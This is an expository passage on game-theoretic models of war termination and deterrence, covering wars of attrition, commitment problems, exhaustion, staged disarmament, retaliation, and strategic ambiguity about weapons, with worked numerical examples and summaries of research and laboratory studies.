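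In the model everyone sees a party quit, but a real party may stop attacking without announcing anything, which makes a lull harder to interpret. Suppose a party that is still in the fight attacks at random times, twice a month on average. It will go a whole month without attacking about 14 per cent of the time. If an observer thought there was an 8 per cent chance that the party had quit just before the lull began, a month without attacks raises this to 39 per cent and a second raises it to 83 per cent. This assumes that a party still in the fight would keep up its usual rate of attack. If it wanted its opponent to relax, it could attack less often for a while, and the lull would be weaker evidence that it had quit.

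Even if the observer is right that the party has stopped, the halt may not last. Quitting is final in the model, so the model does not address the holding condition. A real party that quit because its costs were too high may return if those costs fall or the winner lowers its guard.

### War between fully informed parties

The political scientists Catherine and Jean-Pierre Langlois attribute war to the uncertainty that mixed strategies create. On their view, parties can fight even without private information about strength or costs, because neither knows when the other will give way.

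A variant of the example shows how this is possible. Suppose each party demands 8 of the prize and offers its opponent the remaining 4. Conceding is worth 4 and winning is worth 8, so they are fighting over the difference of 4. If fighting costs each party 1 a month, each has to concede at a rate of 1/4 a month, and the war lasts two months on average. The expected combined cost is 4, so each party expects to end up with 4, although an even split at the start would have given each of them 6. All the facts about strength, costs and aims are common knowledge, and neither party expects the other to break an agreement.

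If the parties really do quit at random, a mediator would have little to uncover, because nobody can reveal a quitting date that has not yet been determined. Gartzke's comparison of the outbreak of war to a coin toss applies almost literally to how this kind of war ends. A mediator could still help by proposing an even split, if the proposal led each party to expect the other to accept it.

The explanation's weakness is that the same assumptions also allow peace, through an equilibrium in which one party concedes at once. The model therefore shows that fully informed parties could fight a war, but not why they would. The explanation seems most convincing where the parties have no precedent or obvious dividing line to guide them.

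### Laboratory tests

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) reported an experiment with 282 participants, some of whom took part in a related type of auction. In the war of attrition, pairs competed for a prize of 100 while a clock on the screen showed their mounting costs. The first to press a button lost. In one version, participants knew their own cost per second and that their opponent's was between 2.2 and 4.4. According to the theory, someone with a cost of 3.3 should hold out for about 18 seconds and someone with a cost of 2.5 for about 65.

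As the theory predicts, people with higher costs quit sooner, but participants overall fought about 21 per cent less than predicted. They did not move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds. Collusion does not seem to explain the shortfall, because people who met a new opponent every round behaved much like those who kept the same one for six rounds. When participants had to choose their limit in advance instead of watching the clock, they fought about 11 per cent less than predicted. Watching the costs mount may make people give up sooner, although the margins of error for the two versions overlap.

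Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found a much closer fit. They ran 16 sessions of 20 rounds with 190 people, who played in pairs as firms sharing a market too small for both. A firm earned 100 a second while both stayed and 400 once it was alone, minus a cost only it knew. Each second there was a 1 per cent chance that the round would end. Oprea and colleagues count 3,800 wars of attrition, but 95 pairs playing 20 rounds make 1,900 contests, so they may have counted each participant separately.

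In the second half of the sessions, the firm with the higher cost left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the firm with the lower cost in 18 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, the round ended before anyone left. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. These figures exclude rounds that ended too early for the predicted exit to happen.

The experiment also tests the effect of stubborn types, because a firm with a cost below 100 profits even while sharing the market and has no reason to leave. About 2 per cent of firms were in this position in the half of the sessions where costs ranged from 95 to 405, compared with about 14 per cent in the other half, where costs ranged from 40 to 460. In theory, the other firms should leave sooner when such opponents are more common, and the results supported this.

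It is not clear why the two experiments differ. One possible reason is that nobody in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiment could profit from fighting on. The theory then allows many equilibria, as it does in the basic model, and people may not have played the one Hörisch and Kirchkamp used as a benchmark.

Neither experiment shows that people quit at random. Participants knew their own costs but not their opponents', so a quitting time that looked random to an opponent could have depended on the participant's own cost, as in Harsanyi's reading of mixed strategies. In 2004, Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman came closer to testing full information by using groups of three who knew one another's costs. Oprea and colleagues report that the person who should have given in did so only 41 per cent of the time. This is evidence against one equilibrium of the game, but it does not show that people were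 randomising at the rates the theory requires.

### When conditions change during the fight

The costs and prizes in the basic model never change. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, let the parties' payoffs while fighting fluctuate and let one party receive more than the other for quitting. With both changes, the parties never quit at random in equilibrium if their decisions depend only on current conditions. This holds however small the fluctuations and the difference are.

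Suppose, to simplify, that two shops share a shrinking market. If neither expected the other to leave, shop A would close when monthly demand fell to 50, because it could sell its building at a good price, and shop B would close at 40. B has no reason to leave while demand is between 40 and 50, so A gains nothing by waiting for B and closes at 50. If the shops are similar enough, there may also be an equilibrium in which B leaves first, but in either case both know in advance who will leave.

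Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, replied that random quitting can survive if it happens only at particular levels of demand. In such an equilibrium, for example, B might close whenever demand touches 40, and A would certainly close if it fell to 35. A stays open below 50 because B may leave at 40, and B is willing to risk staying open at 40 because A will leave at 35. The mixed equilibrium is therefore less fragile than Georgiadis and colleagues concluded, but the constant quitting rate of the basic model does not apply to unequal parties in changing conditions.

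In these models a change in conditions helps both parties or hurts both. Gieczewski studied changes that help one party and hurt the other, such as a shift in market share or in public support during a protest. His model has a single equilibrium, in which each party quits once conditions have turned far enough against it. Until one party reaches that point, both prefer fighting to quitting, because each has a real chance that the war will turn in its favour. A party that values the prize more is more likely to win.

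Suppose two equal parties fight over a prize of 12 at a cost of 1 a month each, and conditions shift slowly with no tendency to favor either side. In Gieczewski's equilibrium, each party expects to gain 3, and the fight lasts three months on average and wastes half the prize. With random quitting, the fight lasts six months on average and wastes the whole prize. Random quitting also makes a war most likely to end at the start, whereas in Gieczewski's equilibrium it rarely ends early, because conditions take time to change. Records of when real conflicts ended could in principle show which model fits better.

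The two explanations also suggest different ways of ending a conflict. If two firms in a price war are each pretending to be stubborn, publishing their accounts could end it at once. Gieczewski argues that publishing them would make no difference if each firm is waiting for its luck to change. A partial concession might help in that case, as long as it weakens the opponent's reason to fight more than the conceding side's. For example, a government facing protests might grant a demand that matters much more to the protesters than to itself. Giving up part of a sum of money would not work, because both sides value money equally. In a war driven by reputation, even a well-chosen concession could look like weakness.

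Gieczewski's result depends on the assumption that advantages do not tend to fade. If a party that was losing ground usually recovered, the model might have several equilibria again.

### When fighting on risks a disaster

In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) replaced the steady losses from fighting with the risk of a disaster that neither party controls, such as the use of nuclear weapons. If one party concedes before a disaster, it receives 1 and its opponent receives 1 plus the value of winning. If the disaster comes first, both receive nothing.

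The rule for quitting rates applies here too. If winning is worth an extra 5 to each party, a party that waits risks losing 1 for the chance to gain 5, so each has to concede at one fifth of the rate at which the disaster occurs. Together they concede at two fifths of that rate, so the chance that someone concedes before the disaster is two in seven, or about 29 per cent.

Sorokin and Winter then asked what happens if the parties understand their own stakes better. Suppose the value of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If each party knows only the average, it acts as if its value were 5, and the chance of peace is 29 per cent. If each learns its own value but not its opponent's, the chance rises to 53 per cent. A party that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because one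 concession is enough to end the confrontation.

Raising the stakes has the opposite effect and can leave both parties worse off. Making the disaster less likely at each stage of escalation does not change the overall chance of peace, because the parties respond by escalating further. In this model, hotlines and buffer zones would not help if they only reduced that risk. This conclusion depends on the parties understanding the risk and adjusting to it exactly, and real governments may do neither.

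Better information can also make peace less likely when only one party receives it. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, the values lie between 0 and 1. B knows its own value exactly, while A knows little more than the average. A concedes almost at once to most opponents, and peace is nearly certain. If A also learned its exact value, it would often hold out longer, and the chance of peace would fall to 87 per cent.

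## Loss of the power to fight

A party that quits a war of attrition keeps its army and can resume fighting later. When a party can no longer fight, its opponents can stop fighting without knowing what it intends. It may have lost its forces in a decisive defeat, used them up over a long war, or handed them over under an agreement. The opponents still have to be sure that the loss is real and will last.

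### Fear of an opponent's future strength

The power to fight matters most in wars that start because one party expects the other to grow stronger. Suppose A and B dispute a revenue of 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If they fight now, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole stream, and the war costs each side 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 6 to A and 2 to B. By next year B will have a stronger army, and A's chance of winning will have fallen permanently to 30 per cent.

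B would like to buy A off, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole revenue, which is 1. From next year, war will be worth 6 to B, so B will not accept less than 6 of the 10, leaving A at most 4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A, and only 2.8 if B uses its new strength to push A down to what A could then get by fighting. Both figures are below the 6 that A can get by fighting now, so A attacks. A deal worth 7 to A and 3 to B would suit both better than war, but A knows that B would break it next year.

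Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the general condition. Write *M*A and *M*B for what each party can secure by fighting now, *M*B′ for what B can secure by fighting next year, *V* for the value of the whole stream and δ for the weight on next year's income. Bargaining breaks down if

δ*M*B′ − *M*B > *V* − (*M*A + *M*B).

The left side measures how fast power shifts, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the saving is 2.

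A smaller or slower shift need not cause a war. If A's chance fell only to 50 per cent, waiting could be worth up to 6.4 to A, so B could offer A enough to keep the peace. The break-even point is a fall to about 46 per cent. Even a fall to 30 per cent need not cause a war if it takes four years, at 10 percentage points a year. A could collect the whole revenue for those four years and 39 per cent of it afterwards. This arrangement would be worth 6 to A at the start, and neither party would do better by fighting at any point.

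Powell showed that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem, because a party that holds back immediately shifts power to its opponent. Territory can also create it if holding the territory makes a party stronger. Fearon had found that parties can hand over such territory bit by bit without fighting, as long as each piece changes the balance of power only slightly, but a piece such as a mountain pass may change it a great deal. In Powell's version, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, war is certain only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points.

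Learning more about the opponent can make war more likely. Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly to find out. According to Powell, Britain went to war after becoming more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Models in which complete information always brings peace cannot easily explain why a state would fight after learning more.

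*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) tested the two explanations against each other in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased how often conflict occurred. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Private information may still matter in other settings, since a strong commitment problem may leave it little room to make things worse. The participants also risked money rather than lives. Quek's case study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War agreed with the experimental results.

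In a later experiment on shifting power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminate such wars, provided the rising party makes a large enough offer at the start. The example shows the same pattern. If war costs each side 2 instead of 1, fighting now is worth 5 to A. Waiting is worth up to 5.5 if B hands over all of the first year's revenue, but at most 4.5 if B hands over none.

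### Complete defeat

If A destroys B's army and can keep it from recovering, the shift in power never happens and A no longer needs a promise from B. Total victory can be attractive even when no shift is coming, because deterring an opponent year after year is expensive. Suppose a country has an income of 1 a year, worth 10 in total, and must spend 0.4 a year on deterrence. Peace is then worth 6. If defeat would mean losing everything, a war that costs 0.5 and has a 70 per cent chance of eliminating the opponent is worth 6.5. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

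If the loser can recover from a defeat, the original problem can return. Suppose A has beaten B, and B would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning if they fought on this year. Fighting on is worth 8 to A. If B will recover to an even chance by next year, waiting is worth at most 6.4 to A, so A has reason to finish B off now. If B can recover only to 30 per cent, waiting can be worth up to 8.2, so A can stop. The most B can recover before A has reason to fight on is about 32 per cent. A victor therefore has to limit how far and how fast the loser recovers, but does not have to keep it helpless for ever.

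Germany's two defeats illustrate the difference between limiting a defeated country's forces and occupying it. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force, but Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, and Hitler openly brought back conscription in 1935. After 1945 the Allies occupied the whole country, and Germany did not go to war with them again. The occupation may explain this, but it was only one of many differences between the two cases. The Cold War also gave the western Allies and West Germany a common opponent.

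Comparing peace after victory with peace after a settlement raises a similar difficulty. Parties that win outright are often much stronger from the start, and their strength might have prevented a second war whatever the terms of the first peace.

Sometimes a victor replaces the loser's government but leaves the country much of its military potential. Whether this should help depends on why the old government fought. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction goes to war because winning would help it stay in office. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize. War is worth 54 to the state and 36 to its opponent, so any settlement that gives the state between 54 and 64 is better for both countries.

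The ruling faction gets 80 per cent of whatever the state has if it keeps office and 20 per cent if it doesn't. It has an even chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. A settlement is therefore worth half the state's share to the faction, while war is worth about 40. So the faction will not settle unless the state gets at least 80, but the opponent will not concede more than 64.

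A new government that did not need to win wars to stay in office could accept 54 to 64, even with the same army. But imposed rulers may be insecure too. If winning a war against the country that installed them would strengthen their position at home, they face the same temptation as the faction they replaced.

### Exhaustion

Most wars between states end before either side is helpless. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (*The Armed Peace*, 2007) found that 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 (64 per cent) ended short of total military victory. These endings are hard to explain if the commitment problem causes war, because it is unclear why parties who still cannot trust each other's promises could settle at the end but not at the beginning.

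Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that fighting destroys what a surprise attack could win. In their main example, two parties have resources of 30 units each and dispute a prize worth 12, for a total of 72 units. In each round they can agree on a division of everything, including their own resources. Each then decides whether to attack, without seeing the other's decision. Each side loses 1 unit in a battle, and there is an 18 per cent chance that one of them is destroyed, in which case the survivor takes everything left. If both attack, they are equally likely to be destroyed. If only one attacks, the other faces the whole 18 per cent risk. Neither party has private information.

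An equal split at the start would give each party 36. But a party that accepted its half and then attacked by surprise would have an 18 per cent chance of taking 70. If the attack was not decisive, the war would go on until the next chance to settle. The attack is worth 37.26 on average, more than the 36 from keeping the peace, so neither party can rely on the other to keep it. The table shows how the temptation to attack changes as the war goes on.

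| Battles fought | Equal share of what is left | Value of a surprise attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 37.26 | war |
| 5 | 31 | 32.23 | war |
| 11 | 25 | 28.32 | war |
| 12 | 24 | 23.97 | peace possible |
| 13 | 23 | 23.09 | war |
| 19 | 17 | 16.84 | peace possible |
| 23 | 13 | 12.67 | peace possible |

After 11 battles, a party risks little by attacking, because if the attack fails, both sides will make peace in the next round. After 12 battles, the next chance to settle is seven battles away, and the prospect of fighting all seven is just enough to deter an attack. The parties don't need to trust each other, because each does slightly better by keeping the peace.

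The parties might have stopped sooner if they could have made stronger threats. The certainty of a fight to exhaustion would deter an attack from the sixth round on, though not in the first five, when there is so much to win. But neither party believes the other would fight to exhaustion, since both know they will want to settle after 12 battles. The prospect of an early peace makes each attack less risky and so keeps the war going. Leventoğlu and Slantchev suggest that a party might do better to hide its willingness to negotiate, though they admit that this is hard to do while negotiating.

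If the war reaches the settlement, the parties have together spent 24 on a prize worth 12. Each ends up with 24, but would have kept its original 30 if it had given up the prize and been left in peace. Both parties still calculate correctly at every step. At the outset, each expects about 31 from the war because it might win everything, and later it disregards losses it can't recover. Many analysts have instead explained escalation in war by the apparent irrationality of people who bid more than a dollar for a dollar in laboratory auctions.

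Both parties survive 12 battles only about 9 per cent of the time, so more than nine in ten of these wars end with the destruction of one side. The example shows that a settlement can resolve a commitment problem, but far fewer of its wars end short of total victory than in reality, where 64 per cent did. Different numbers in the example could produce more settlements.

The predicted timing of peace is also sensitive to small changes in the model's inputs. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's formula, raising the chance of destruction from 18 to 18.1 per cent would bring peace after 11 battles instead of 12. The general pattern, in which opportunities for peace become more frequent as resources run down, is more believable than any predicted date.

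Richer parties fight longer. If each started with 35 instead of 30, they would fight 17 battles before settling, and each would still end up with 24. An outsider who gave each side 5 at the start would therefore prolong the conflict by five battles and leave neither side better off.

Exhaustion leads to a negotiated peace only if both sides tire at about the same rate. Suppose the prize is still 12, but A has resources of 1, enough for one more battle, while B has 29. One battle would reduce the total, including the prize, from 42 to 40. B has a 9 per cent chance of being destroyed in that battle and otherwise wins, so fighting is worth 36.4 to B. A would need at least 7.2, or 18 per cent of 40, to refrain from a surprise attack. Together they would need 43.6, which is more than the 42 available, so B fights the last battle and the war most likely ends in A's complete defeat.

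The model assumes that peace is final and leaves out recovery, but in reality both sides would rebuild. In the example, if each party recovered from 24 to 25, a gain of about 4 per cent, that would be enough to restart the war, because each would be back in its position after 11 battles, when a surprise attack was worth 28.32. An exhausted peace therefore meets the holding condition only while the parties stay poor, or if they recover in ways that leave less to gain from surprise. They may need something else to keep the peace, such as better defences, before they are rich again.

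### Giving up weapons in turns

Disarmament by agreement could avoid this destruction, but demanding it can cause the problem it is meant to solve. In the earlier example, with revenue of 1 a year, fighting is worth 4 to rebels who have an even chance of winning a war that costs each side 1. If they hand over their weapons and their chance drops to 10 per cent at once, they can count on at most 2.8, so they refuse. If they disarm over four years, so that their chance falls by 10 percentage points a year, the government can give them at least as much as fighting would, provided they receive most of the revenue in the early years.

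In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied how two parties might arrange such a sequence. In their model, the parties take turns giving up options for good. Either can stop the process on its turn, and then both choose from whatever options remain. Nobody enforces the plan, so each step has to leave both parties better off continuing than stopping. Their first example has the following payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

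| | B cooperates | B attacks | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A sabotages | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

At first, attacking is each party's best choice whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1. Now A gives up the option to attack. If B stops disarmament there and attacks, A's best reply is sabotage, and both get 0.5. If B also gives up that option, cooperation becomes the best choice for both, and each gets 3. B therefore disarms too. A knows this, so it can safely disarm first.

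Neither party has to trust the other's intentions, but A needs to keep the option of sabotage. If A gave up both attack and sabotage, it could only cooperate, and B would attack and get 4. A can't win by sabotage, but having the option makes betrayal unprofitable for B. It may therefore be safer to remove only a party's best weapon than to disarm it completely.

If sabotage is not available, no sequence of complete removals works, because whoever disarms first gets a payoff of 0. Deng and Conitzer avoided this problem by letting each party lower the highest probability with which it can attack, which limits its mixed strategies. A party that can attack with a probability of at most 50 per cent is still unpredictable, but less dangerous. The limit can also represent a quantity, such as the share of its forces that a party keeps.

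Suppose the parties take turns halving their limits, and A goes first, cutting its limit from 100 to 50 per cent. If B stops there and attacks for certain, it gets 2.5 on average, because A still attacks half the time. Complete disarmament would give B 3, so B has reason to continue. Big unilateral cuts fail because the other side can then gain more by attacking than from peace. If A had cut its limit to 20 per cent in one step, for example, B could have stopped and got 3.4.

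Neither party must know which step is the last. If they knew, whoever was due to take it would refuse, the other would then refuse the step before, and so on back to the first. One solution is to end the process at random. Let δ now be the chance that it ends after each step, with both parties then choosing under whatever limits they have reached. Deng and Conitzer calculate that the plan holds if δ is at most two thirds and each party cuts its limit to no less than 1 / (3(1 − δ)) of its previous level. If δ is 10 per cent, for example, each cut can take a limit down to 37 per cent of its previous level, so halving it is safe.

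Partial disarmament can be better for both parties than complete disarmament. If a successful attack on a cooperating opponent yields 12 instead of 4, the parties cannot reach full cooperation, because each would stop disarming before then. But they can approach limits of 50 per cent, where each gets 4 on average. This is more than the 3 each would get from full cooperation, because the gains from attacking now outweigh the losses.

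More generally, gradual limits can secure any feasible pair of payoffs in which each party gets more than it could guarantee itself at the start. Plans with more steps come closer to the target payoffs. When parties can only remove whole options, a suitable sequence may not exist, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Weapons that parties can reduce a few at a time should therefore be easier to negotiate away than a single decisive weapon.

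These results assume that both parties can see each cut and that nobody can reverse it. Hidden reserves undermine the first assumption. In the example with sabotage, suppose B suspects that A has secretly kept the ability to attack. If B disarms, it gets 3 from an honest A and nothing from a dishonest one. If B stops disarming, it gets 0.5 from an honest A and 1 from a dishonest one. B should therefore go on disarming unless it thinks the chance that A has kept this ability is above 71 per cent.

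But A gets 4 instead of 3 if it hides a weapon and B disarms. If hiding a weapon is easy, B should expect any A that cares only about these payoffs to hide one, and B's suspicion soon passes 71 per cent. The agreement then depends on inspection good enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

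## A surviving ability to retaliate

Parties that cannot verify disarmament may do better to keep some weapons. In Deng and Conitzer's example, A could safely give up its ability to attack because it kept the ability to sabotage B. The same reasoning applies to parties that keep whole armies. Each may still want what the other has, but the fighting can stay stopped if each expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from attacking.

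### How much retaliation is enough

Suppose an attack would gain A 10, and retaliation by B would do A 40 of damage. If B retaliates with probability *q*, attacking is worth 10 − 40*q* to A, so A has no reason to attack once *q* reaches 25 per cent. With a gain of *G* and damage of *D*, the condition is

qD ≥ G.

B does not need to know A's plans, but it needs some idea of what A would gain. If the gain were 30, the chance of retaliation would have to be 75 per cent, and if the gain were more than 40, even certain retaliation would not deter A.

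The condition also covers opponents who choose at random whether to attack. Choosing this way, called a mixed strategy, makes sense for a party only if attacking is worth as much to it as holding back. Once retaliation makes attacking worth less, its best plan is never to attack, and only a party that ignores the consequences would remain a danger.

B may lose most of its weapons in the attack. Suppose each weapon has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and one is enough to do the damage. With five weapons, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, which is too low. With six it is 26 per cent, which is just enough.

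This assumes that B will certainly use any weapon that survives. But retaliation can't undo the attack and may bring further damage on B, so A may doubt that B would retaliate. The chance of retaliation is then the chance that a weapon survives multiplied by the chance that B is willing to use it. The table shows how many weapons B needs.

| Chance that each weapon survives | B certain to retaliate | 80% willing | 50% willing |
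|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B's willingness to retaliate is below 25 per cent, no number of weapons is enough to deter A. Protecting weapons can also help more than adding them, especially if A could find them all at once. If B keeps all its weapons at one base, and A either finds the base and destroys everything there or misses it, a hundred weapons are no more likely to survive than one.

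Whether A is deterred depends on A's estimate of these chances, so a sixth weapon that A doesn't know about does not deter it. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, writes that an opponent has to perceive both the capability and the will to carry out a threat.

### Threats left to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be disastrous for both parties. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers roped together and quarrelling beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip, and the other may give way to end the danger.

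Suppose A seizes something worth 10 to each party. A general war would leave A 40 worse off than if it had seized nothing, and B 20 worse off than if it accepted the loss. B will not start such a war on purpose. But it could send troops into the disputed area, with a 25 per cent chance that a clash grows into a general war and a 75 per cent chance that A gives back what it took. This is worth 2.5 to B on average (three quarters of 10, less a quarter of 20), so B is willing to do it. A then expects to lose 10 (a quarter of 40), so it does better to seize nothing. B can therefore credibly threaten to risk a war even though it could not credibly threaten to start one.

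The raider and the defender with two depots randomised to avoid being anticipated. Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, described this as the point of randomising in games of pure conflict. A threat, by contrast, works only if the opponent knows the odds, at least roughly. If B would retaliate with a probability of 30 per cent but A thinks it is 20 per cent, A attacks expecting to gain 2, when on average it will lose 2.

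Britain's policy before the First World War may have caused such an error. According to the essay *Ambiguity causes conflict*, Britain avoided explicit commitments on the continent, and German leaders took this to mean that Britain would probably stay out of a war. The French expected British support. A clear promise might not have stopped Germany, whose war plan relied on defeating France quickly.

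Unpredictability also weakens deterrence when a party might strike without provocation. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating if A attacks and a 10 per cent chance of doing A the same damage if A holds back. Attacking then raises A's risk by only 20 percentage points. That adds 8 to its expected loss, less than the gain of 10. A party that wants to deter others therefore has to be reliably peaceful towards those who leave it alone.

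### Surrender as a bargain

The loser of a war can also use its remaining forces to bargain. Kecskemeti (1958) developed this idea in *Strategic Surrender*, a study for the RAND Corporation of how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. He argued that in a surrender, the winner and loser agree to skip a last round of fighting, and the loser gives up the use of its remaining fighting capability. Suppose the winner is certain to win the last battle but would suffer losses worth 8 in fighting it. The winner should still be willing to concede anything worth less than 8 to avoid the battle.

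Amrine (1958), in a review also called *Strategic Surrender*, found this convincing in all four cases. France kept partial sovereignty in 1940, and Germany avoided a long final campaign. Even in May 1945, Admiral Dönitz's caretaker government had something to gain by stalling. German forces surrendered readily to the British and Americans while fighting on against the Russians, and 2.5 to 3 million soldiers and civilians escaped the Russian advance.

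Such a bargain is weak because the loser gives up the means of enforcing it. In *Concluding a War*, the economist C. E. Ayres considered France's surrender a total defeat, from which only the Allied victory saved it. He wrote that nobody knew in June 1940 how thoroughly a totalitarian conqueror could dominate a defeated country. Later events support his view of the terms. Germany occupied the rest of mainland France in November 1942, and the French navy could only sink its own ships at Toulon to keep them out of German hands.

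A winner has the opposite worry, that the loser will recover and fight again. The political scientist Dan Reiter, presenting his book *How Wars End* on Rorotoko, argues that a party with this fear may pursue total victory despite the losses and its doubts about winning. But a demand for unconditional surrender can have other purposes. According to *How do wars end*, published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, Roosevelt and Churchill adopted the policy in January 1943 to placate Stalin, who wanted them to open a second front that year.

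Kecskemeti (1970), in *Political Rationality in Ending War*, returned to the question of when both sides accept a military outcome as final. Each side must judge whether renewed effort could reverse the outcome and whether the stake would justify that effort. He doubted that anyone could make the second judgement objectively, because losses and political gains have no common measure. The same doubt applies to the deterrence condition, which compares a gain of 10 with damage of 40 as if they were sums of money. The comparison is most reliable when the damage exceeds the gain by so much that the choice of measure hardly matters.

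### Weapons that may or may not exist

A party may deter others with weapons it does not have. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, studied a large power, A, deciding whether to attack a small power, B, which may have developed advanced weapons. Some types of A always attack and some never do. The rest are opportunists, who would attack B if it were unarmed, or if it were armed and they thought it likely to share its weapons with terrorists. B may therefore keep quiet even if it is armed, since A might take an open display of weapons as a sign that B is dangerous.

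Suppose B loses 10 if attacked while unarmed and 2 if attacked while armed. A weapons programme costs 2.4 and works half the time. If inspectors publish the result, A has an 80 per cent chance of attacking an unarmed B and a 10 per cent chance of attacking an armed B. Weapons then cut B's expected loss from 8 to 0.2. Because the programme works only half the time, it is worth half that reduction, or 3.9. This is more than the programme costs, so B starts it.

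If the result stays secret, A attacks as often when B is armed as when it isn't, so weapons help B only once the fighting starts. If A attacks with a probability of 60 per cent, the programme is worth 2.4, exactly what it costs, so B is willing to arm only some of the time. A attacks at this rate in equilibrium because, if it attacked more often, B would always arm and more opportunists would hold back. If it attacked less often, B would not arm and more of them would attack.

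In this example, secrecy reduces arming but raises the chance of an attack to 60 per cent, from an average of 45 per cent with inspections. B still does slightly better with secrecy, losing 6 on average instead of 6.5, because it no longer has a strong reason to pay for the programme.

Baliga and Sjöström found that if weapons are expensive enough to develop, every type of A also prefers secrecy, because B is then less likely to arm. If weapons are cheaper, some opportunists want inspections to avoid attacking an armed opponent. But A cannot promise to spare B if inspectors find it unarmed, so a demand for inspections makes B more likely to arm. This result depends on the inspectors reporting to an opponent who might take advantage of what they find.

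Iraq is Baliga and Sjöström's main example. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded in 2003. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* analyses how a policy that deters an opponent who preys on weakness may provoke one who fears future strength. Israel has also been ambiguous about its nuclear weapons, to deter attack without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

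In these cases one side starts with private information. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, showed that states may create the uncertainty themselves. In their model, states have no private information at first, but they choose how much to arm before they bargain, and each has reason to keep the other unsure of its choice.

An example with a prize of 100 shows why. B can arm secretly at a cost of 10. It would expect 45 from a war if armed and 30 if not. A would expect 35 from fighting an armed B. If A were sure B had armed, it would offer 45, but then B could save 10 by not arming. If A were sure B had not armed, it would offer 30, but then B could arm, refuse the offer and get 35 after paying for its weapons. So A must not be able to predict whether B will arm. In equilibrium, B arms with a probability of three in seven, and A offers 30 two-thirds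 of the time and 45 otherwise. They fight whenever an armed B gets the low offer, which happens 29 per cent of the time.

Some outside interventions make war more likely. Meirowitz, Morelli and their co-authors found that making war less destructive across the board increases the probability of conflict, and that raising the cost of arming makes destructive wars more likely. Both effects appear in the example. If each side lost 5 less in a war, the chance of war would rise from 29 to 40 per cent, mainly because B would arm more often. If arming cost 12 instead of 10, the chance would rise to 34 per cent, because A would make the low offer more often. B stops arming, and the danger disappears, only when arming costs 15 or more.

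The risk of war also depends on how much uncertainty there is. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that divides resources with an opposing group whose military strength is uncertain. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace if the uncertainty is small, but prefers to risk war if the uncertainty is large. A residual deterrent may therefore be safer if opponents know roughly how large it is but not where to find it.

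### What the attacking troops know

A party can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail, which McCallion counts as deterrence alongside the threat of punishment. The people who carry out the attack may then matter as much as the general who orders it. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) examines how the troops' information affects their willingness to obey. In a Colonel Blotto game, two generals divide their troops among several battlefields. This version has two battlefields, each defender can capture one attacker, and attackers refuse to fight if they think their risk of capture is above some limit.

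Suppose two attackers face two defenders across two battlefields. One attacker is assigned to each battlefield, and both defenders are on the left. If the attackers know how both sides have divided their troops but not which of them goes where, each faces a 50 per cent risk of capture. If neither will accept a risk above 40 per cent, both refuse to attack. If they also know their own assignments, the one on the left faces certain capture and refuses, but the one on the right faces no risk, attacks and wins that battlefield.

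Now suppose four attackers each have a limit of 60 per cent. Three are assigned to the left and one to the right, and both defenders are again on the left. If the attackers don't know their assignments, all four see a 50 per cent risk, so they attack and win both battlefields. If they do know, the three on the left see a 67 per cent risk and refuse to attack, so the attackers win only on the right.

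Mott and colleagues proved that if the attackers' limit is below the ratio of defenders to attackers, telling them where they will fight can only help the attacking general. Otherwise, it can only help the defender. A defender with few troops may therefore want the attackers to know the local risks, while a defender with many may prefer them to know only the average risk.

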